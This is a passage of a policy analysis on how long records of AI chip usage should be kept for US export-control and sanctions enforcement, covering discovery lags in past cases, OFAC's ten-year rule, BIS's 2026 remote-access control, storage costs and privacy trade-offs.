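The official start of a cartel is often the earliest date with surviving evidence, or a date that the companies negotiated with the authorities. Harrington and Wei therefore expect official dates to make cartels look shorter than they were. Similarly, the first violation listed in a BIS settlement can be later than the company's actual first violation, because BIS chooses which violations to charge and the company agrees to the final list.

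Even a rise in enforcement is hard to interpret. Harrington and Chang (2009) point out in *Birth and Death of Cartels* that a new policy can change both how many cartels exist and how often they are discovered, while researchers see only the discovered ones. BIS reports that its administrative penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, but about $95 million of the 2025 total came from Cadence, whose violations had ended in 2021. The increase is therefore not evidence that companies broke the rules more often in 2025.

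### What tax audits can add

Tax researchers have better data because the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has audited randomly chosen returns. An ordinary audit starts with a suspicious return, but a random one can also uncover cheating that nobody suspected. *Approaches for Estimating Noncompliance* (1999) describes several methods, including intensive checks of a small sample.

Auditors still miss some violations. *Detection-controlled estimation*, named after the title of a 1990 paper by the economist Jonathan Feinstein, tries to correct for this by estimating violations and detection together. In *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and its Detection* (1991), Feinstein applied the method to IRS audits from 1982 and 1985, using one equation for the amount of evasion and another for the fraction that examiners detected. He also reported how much detection rates varied between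 examiners.

Researchers can use that variation to estimate how much evasion auditors miss. Suppose two examiners each receive 100 similar tax returns, and one finds evasion in 40 while the other finds it in 20. The second examiner probably missed at least half of the evasion. If the first examiner found all of it, the true evasion rate is 40%, but if the first examiner found only four-fifths, the rate is 50%. The estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how much evasion the best examiners find.

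Published BIS and OFAC cases can't support this kind of estimate because they include only detected violations, with no matching sample of transactions that investigators checked and found to be legal. BIS's end-use checks, in which officials verify who now has the exported goods and how they are using them, could provide such a sample. BIS completed 1,786 checks after shipment in the year to September 2025. However, it generally directs such checks at shipments it considers risky, so the violation rate among them would not apply to exports as a whole.

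Random checks would be more useful. If BIS checked 400 randomly chosen shipments of AI chips and found violations in 20, the detected rate would be 5%, with a margin of error from roughly 3% to 8%. To estimate the discovery lag as well, researchers would need to know how long ordinary enforcement would have taken to find those 20 violations. BIS couldn't ignore known violations to measure this, but it could check whether it already had a tip or an open file on each one.

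Inspectors would also need a reliable way to recognize a violation. In the Super Micro case, the company's compliance staff allegedly counted replicas as real servers. A second team with better methods could recheck some of the sites to find out how often the first team was fooled.

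## How long AI chip usage records would have to be kept

Going by the discovery dates in published cases, a five-year retention period is usually long enough for a company that stops deleting records once it learns of an inquiry. The argument for keeping AI chip usage records for ten years rests on five claims:

1. Records should last as long as the government can bring a case.
2. Misuse of an AI chip can fall under a law with a ten-year limit.
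3. Real delays often exceed five years.
4. Usage records can prove things that shipping papers can't.
5. The benefit of keeping the records exceeds the cost.

The claim about ten-year laws is the weakest, because most AI chip cases are export-control cases with a five-year limit. The claim about what usage records can prove became much stronger in November 2026, when BIS began restricting who may use AI chips remotely.

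### OFAC's change from five years to ten

Since 12 March 2025, anyone who takes part in a transaction covered by OFAC's sanctions rules has had to keep "a full and accurate record" of it for at least ten years instead of five. For frozen property, the ten years start only when the freeze ends. A bank that froze an account in 2022 and released it in 2030 would have to keep the records until 2040.

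OFAC lengthened the retention period to match the new ten-year limitation period. Its notice of the change, *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties* (2024), gives no other reason and has no figures on how long cases take. OFAC called the burden "minimal" because businesses probably keep such records anyway, though it expected some temporary extra cost while they changed their procedures and storage. It counted about 2.5 million responses a year under the reporting rules and estimated that the longer period would add no time to any of them.

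That estimate may not apply to AI chips. A company keeps invoices for its accounts and taxes whether or not OFAC requires it, but a data centre operator may have no use for an hourly log of each chip after a few months.

*Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) summarizes the three relevant comments OFAC received. One supported the change but found the rule broad and asked for guidance on when it applied. Another asked for more time to buy storage and adjust. OFAC replied that companies had known about the new law since April 2024 and had received six months' notice of the rule.

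The remaining comment was about a conflict with European Union (EU) law. An EU anti-money-laundering directive requires banks to delete customers' transaction records five years after the business relationship ends or after a one-off transaction. National governments can allow up to five more years where they consider it necessary for fighting money laundering or terrorist financing, so the conflict is sharper in some countries. OFAC acknowledged the "potential tension" and said it already considers conflicts between laws when it assesses a violation under its enforcement guidelines. It adopted the rule unchanged, so a European bank that follows the directive would depend on OFAC's leniency.

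OFAC's rule also came too late to protect some records. Congress extended the limitation period in April 2024, but the longer retention period started almost eleven months later. A company could lawfully delete its records of a June 2019 payment in June 2024, although OFAC had until June 2029 to bring a case over it. The same gap affected transactions from late April 2019 to early March 2020. If Congress gives BIS ten years to bring cases, BIS could avoid this gap by changing its retention rule on the day the law takes effect.

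The usual objection to matching the two periods is that a record has to last only until someone orders its keeper to preserve it. If OFAC discovers a violation in the third year and orders the records preserved then, a three-year retention rule is enough, even if OFAC brings the case in the ninth. Supporters can reply that nobody knows in advance when a violation will surface. An innocent company may also need its records for as long as an agency can accuse it. These are good reasons to keep some records for the full period, but they don't show that every kind is worth keeping that long.

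OFAC's reasoning, that records should be kept for as long as the limitation period, also leads to a different retention period for export controls. BIS has five years to bring a case and already requires exporters to keep export records for that long, so the requirement would stay at five years.

### When misuse of a chip falls under a ten-year law

The ten-year limit applies to sanctions violations involving AI chips. A US cloud company could face an OFAC case for renting chips to an Iranian university or to a business half-owned by a sanctioned Russian. OFAC's retention rule already covers such rentals because they are transactions. However, the rule does not mention computer logs, and a company might reasonably think that a contract and invoices make a full record.

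A sale to an ordinary Chinese company usually falls under ECRA alone. So does the new control on remote access, because Commerce issued it under ECRA (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would expand BIS's authority to regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The act would amend ECRA, so the five-year limit would apply there too.

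The better argument for ten years is that the operator can't tell in advance which law will matter. Extreme Networks did not recognize that its Russian customer's majority owner was under sanctions, even though the customer was named in the contract. A data centre that discovers such an owner in the seventh year will want that customer's logs, and it can only be sure of having them if it has kept every customer's logs.

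That is a lot of data to keep about lawful customers in order to catch a few violators. A data centre could instead keep the customer's identity and the amount of computing power it rented for ten years, and delete the hourly detail sooner. BIS could also define the retention period as "the limitation period for the violation" instead of a fixed number of years. H.R. 8202, the bill to extend BIS's limitation period to ten years, would then lengthen the retention period too, but operators would find it harder to program a deletion date that Congress can change.

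### Remote access, and what only usage records can show

For most of the history of cloud computing, renting out a chip did not count as an export. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its rules and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could rent one in another country, and a log of who used the chip would have been evidence of a lawful rental.

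BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, changed this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company that is based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company counts as based there if it or its parent company has its headquarters there.

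BIS set the threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

The control also applies if the use changes after the chips arrive. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 2,000 H100s in January 2027 for Japanese customers, and in June 2029 starts renting 900 of them to the Tokyo subsidiary of a Chinese company. The 900 chips have a combined TPP of about 14.2 million, so the data centre needs a licence. If it doesn't get one, an investigator will need the rental contract, the invoices or the usage records to find the violation, because the 2027 shipping papers accurately record a lawful sale.

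The example also shows why the retention period has to run from the chip's use rather than its export. Five years from the January 2027 export would end in January 2032, when the first records of the Chinese rental would be less than three years old.

Splitting the rental between two sites might not avoid the control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold covers "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. If the Japanese company put 450 chips in Osaka and 450 in Tokyo, each site would provide only about 7.1 million TPP. To show that the sites were linked, investigators would need records from both for the same period, and a gap in either set could cause the case to fail.

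One exemption depends on what the chips computed. Running commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people, doesn't count towards the control. A log that lists only the customer, the number of chips and the hours isn't enough to tell whether the chips ran an online shop's recommendations or trained a large language model. A log detailed enough to show the difference would contain much more information about the customer's business.

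Contracts and invoices often show who rented what, and in an honest company they may be enough. But a dishonest company can write any name on an invoice, as Extreme's Russian staff did in their customer database. Usage records are harder to invent if each chip signs its own entries with a secret key stored inside it, because an operator who edits an entry can't produce a matching signature. The replica servers in the Super Micro case could not have produced signed records of this kind.

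Signed records can show, for example, that account 4471 used 900 chips in June 2029, but not that a Chinese company secretly owned the business behind the account. Investigators need ownership papers and perhaps a witness to establish that. A smuggler in Shenzhen also won't give BIS any logs, so the most useful sign in a smuggling case may be that a chip supposedly working in Malaysia has stopped reporting from there.

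The rule already makes companies collect some of this information. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including whether companies from the restricted countries own any part of them, directly or indirectly. US-headquartered companies are exempt from the rule's new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries if they file monthly reports, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS amended its general recordkeeping rules in the same package.

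A monthly report gives BIS a copy that the company can't delete, so there is less need for a long retention period. But the report contains only what the company chose or was required to include.

In January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS stopped refusing applications to export certain advanced chips to China and began deciding them case by case. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the final recipients there have a related duty to screen their own customers, to stop unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A screening file from 2026 would show whom the recipient approved, but only a usage record would show who then logged in.

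A ten-year retention period can't help if the records were never made, and some governments lack even basic customer lists. Malaysia's trade minister said in December 2026 that officials were struggling to enforce the new rules because they had no proper records of chip customers in the country, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Malaysia asked the United States for the customers' names.

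### How often the first record would have survived

The table applies four retention periods to the cases timed earlier and shows how often a record made on the day of the first violation would still have existed at three later points. The middle column adds two years to the discovery lag, to allow for investigators who need that long to reach a distributor or data centre that has had no warning.

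| Retention period | First known sign that the government knew (11 cases) | Two years after that sign (11 cases) | Public penalty (25 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7 (64%) | 1 (9%) | 2 (8%) |
| 5 years | 10 (91%) | 7 (64%) | 9 (36%) |
| 7 years | 11 (100%) | 10 (91%) | 14 (56%) |
| 10 years | 11 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 25 (100%) |

Two cases fall almost exactly on a boundary, and the table counts the records as surviving in both. BIS contacted Coastal PVA about three years after its first violation. OFAC penalized GVA Capital about seven years after its first violation, for which only the year, 2018, is given. Reclassifying either case would change each count that depends on it by one.

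The time from violation to penalty often exceeds five years. In 16 of the 25 cases, a record kept for five years would have been gone before the penalty. But a violator under investigation has to preserve its records long before the penalty, so the right-hand column overstates the loss. That column matters mainly for a company that first hears about the case when the agency announces it, and by then the company's records are usually too late to be of use.

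The middle column is the best guide for data centres, whose operators may not know that a customer is under investigation. Raising retention from five years to seven would have preserved the first record in three more cases, two of which needed only six years. Raising it from seven to ten would have preserved the first record in one more, an OFAC case involving an individual who advised an Iranian software company.

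Eleven cases can't settle how long records should be kept. Even if they were a random sample, 10 out of 11 would be compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. They are not a random sample, because violations found too late to punish seldom become public cases. Under the earlier model with a mean discovery lag of seven years, records kept for five years would still exist at discovery in only 51% of violations, and records kept for ten years in 76%.

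Those later discoveries would help BIS less than they seem to, because if it finds an export violation in the eighth year, it is usually too late to bring a case, even with perfect logs. Old records can still help when a company waives the time limit, as Cadence and Vizocom did, or when prosecutors use them to prove a conspiracy that continued into recent years.

A shorter retention period would have been enough for the six public AI chip prosecutions. In five of them, keeping records for three years would have preserved them from the start of the alleged conduct until the charges, and five years would have covered all six. However, the AI chip rules are so new that no case could have taken much longer.

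### What storage would cost

A small usage record costs almost nothing to keep. Suppose each chip produces a one-kilobyte entry every hour, enough for a serial number, a location, a customer account, a rough measure of activity and a signature. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, each chip would produce 8.76 megabytes, about the size of two or three phone photos. A million chips would produce 8.76 terabytes a year, or 87.6 terabytes in ten years.

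Storing the full ten years of records for all one million chips would cost about $26,000 a year, or 2.6 cents per chip per year, assuming a price of $25 per terabyte per month. Storing five years of records would cost half as much. By comparison, the servers in the EarthMade case cost about $35,000 per chip.

| Entries per chip | Data from a million chips after ten years | Storage cost per year |
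|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 88 terabytes | $26,000 |
| One a minute | 5,256 terabytes | $1.6 million |
| One a second | 315,360 terabytes | $95 million |

The cost of keeping records therefore depends far more on how often a chip makes an entry than on how long the operator keeps it. Doubling the retention period doubles the cost, while going from hourly entries to one every second multiplies it by 3,600. Even at one entry per second, the cost is about $95 per chip per year, which is noticeable but small compared with the price of the hardware.

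Disks are probably a small part of the total cost. The operator also needs engineers to build the system, safeguards against tampering, and people who can still read the 2027 file format in 2037. If that took a staff of three at a total cost of $500,000 a year, they would cost 19 times as much as the disks in the hourly example. Most of this work is also necessary for a five-year log, so extending the log to ten years costs much less than having one at all.

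Chips could store the records themselves, since ten years of hourly entries take up only about 88 megabytes. But a data centre may scrap a chip after several years, and a smuggler who takes a chip also gets its log, so it is safer to keep a copy elsewhere. If the operator keeps the copy, BIS or an independent company could hold a *hash* of each chip's daily entries, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. A 32-byte hash per chip per day comes to about 117 gigabytes for a million chips over ten years, which would fit on a memory card.

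The hash would reveal deletion or editing without revealing the contents, provided that each day's entries include some random data to prevent guessing. It can't restore a deleted log, so an investigator would know that a record from 3 June 2029 had existed but not what it contained.

### Privacy, trade secrets and theft

Hourly logs are cheap to store, but a leak can be damaging. Several months of logs would show when an AI company began a large training run, how many chips it used and when it finished. A competitor could use this to estimate when the company's next model would be released. An intelligence service would also want to know where the largest groups of chips are and who depends on them.

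Keeping records longer increases both the amount that one theft can expose and the chance that any given record is stolen. If, hypothetically, thieves had a 2% chance of stealing an operator's log archive each year, a record kept for five years would have about a 10% chance of being stolen, and one kept for ten years about 18%.

Each old record would probably do less harm than a new one. The schedule of a 2027 training run will have little commercial value in 2036, because rivals will have seen the resulting model years earlier. Customer names and records of a government agency's use of AI stay sensitive for longer. Deleting sensitive fields early would reduce the risk more than deleting the whole record a few years sooner.

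Logs tied to an individual's account are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to delete such data when they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. A US legal duty alone doesn't justify keeping the logs, because the GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only those under EU law or the law of an EU member state. A company might still argue that it has a legitimate interest in keeping them to answer investigators, but that argument gets harder to make as the logs get older. Recording a corporate customer's name without individual users would avoid much of the problem.

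Encryption helps protect the records from thieves, and the operator can split the key so that nobody can open old records alone. But if a company loses its half of the key years later, nobody can read the records or use them as evidence.

### What chip-security proposals require

Most proposals for monitoring AI chips concern where a chip is now. Senator Cotton (2025), an Arkansas Republican, asked the Commerce Secretary to work with companies on software and firmware (the basic software built into a device) that would make chips sent to Malaysia harder to divert. His letter also cites the White House's plan to explore location checks on advanced chips, but it does not mention how long anybody should keep the results.

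Cotton also sponsored the Chip Security Act, which may pass as part of the 2026 defence bill. As introduced in May 2025, it would have let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, with no set retention period. The version in the defence bill may set one. Without one, BIS could learn from a daily location check in 2031 that a chip is in Singapore but have no record of where it was in 2028.

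In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit made a more ambitious proposal, that firmware on AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained, in a form an inspector could check later. The developer would separately keep enough information about the training run to prove how it had produced that model. If inspectors visit every few months, the snapshot on the chip needs to last only until the next visit. An export-control investigation has no such schedule and may begin with a tip about something that happened four years ago, so a log designed for inspections could be gone long before investigators need it.

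### Five years, less than five, or more than ten

Keeping records for five years would fit current law. Companies already keep export records that long, BIS usually can't charge older violations, and a data centre would have fewer records to protect than under a longer requirement. But the records could be deleted just as BIS's deadline for bringing a case arrives. If BIS finds a violation two months before its deadline and needs three months to identify the right data centre, the operator may have deleted the first entries by then. Keeping records for an extra year would fix this and cost very little, so six years is a better choice than five even under the current limit.

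Some privacy advocates would prefer a much shorter period, with a duty to preserve records on request. The United States has used this approach for internet companies. Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), investigators can require a provider to preserve the records it already has for 90 days, and can renew the request once. They don't need a court order at that stage. This approach mostly lets lawful customers' records be deleted on schedule and keeps only suspects' records for longer.

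A preservation request works well when investigators catch a scheme in progress. The subpoena to Applied Materials came within about six weeks of its last charged violation, so even a one-year log would have contained the most recent activity. But requests often come too late to save records from the start of a scheme. With two-year retention, a request made at the first known sign that the government knew would have saved a record of the first violation in at most 5 of the 11 cases. A request can also alert a suspect if the data centre tells them about it.

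Regular inspections would make it safer to keep records for only a short time. BIS's 2024 *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a way to approve trusted data centres in advance, so that they could receive chips more quickly. BIS could inspect an approved data centre's logs every year and then let it delete the details. Data centres outside such a scheme would still need to keep their logs long enough for somebody to become suspicious.

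Records may also be worth keeping for more than ten years, because prosecutors waiting for foreign evidence can have up to thirteen years to bring a sanctions case. A conspiracy can have begun even earlier. One of the emails BIS used against Cadence was 11 years old when the company settled.

But prosecutors who ask a judge for more time already know about the case and can order people to preserve what they have. Cadence's lawyers discovered the problem in 2020, when that email was six years old, and from then on the company had good reason to keep it. A longer general rule would help only with a conspiracy that stayed hidden for more than ten years, and the published cases include none. It would also keep millions of lawful customers' records in storage for longer.

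An operator could keep some records longer than others. For example, it could store the hourly log for six years, then reduce it to one monthly entry per chip, with the customer's name and the hours of use, and keep that until the tenth year. At one kilobyte each, ten years of monthly entries for a million chips would take up 120 gigabytes. These entries could show in 2036 that a Chinese company had rented 900 chips in Japan in 2029, but not whether it had used them to train a language model.
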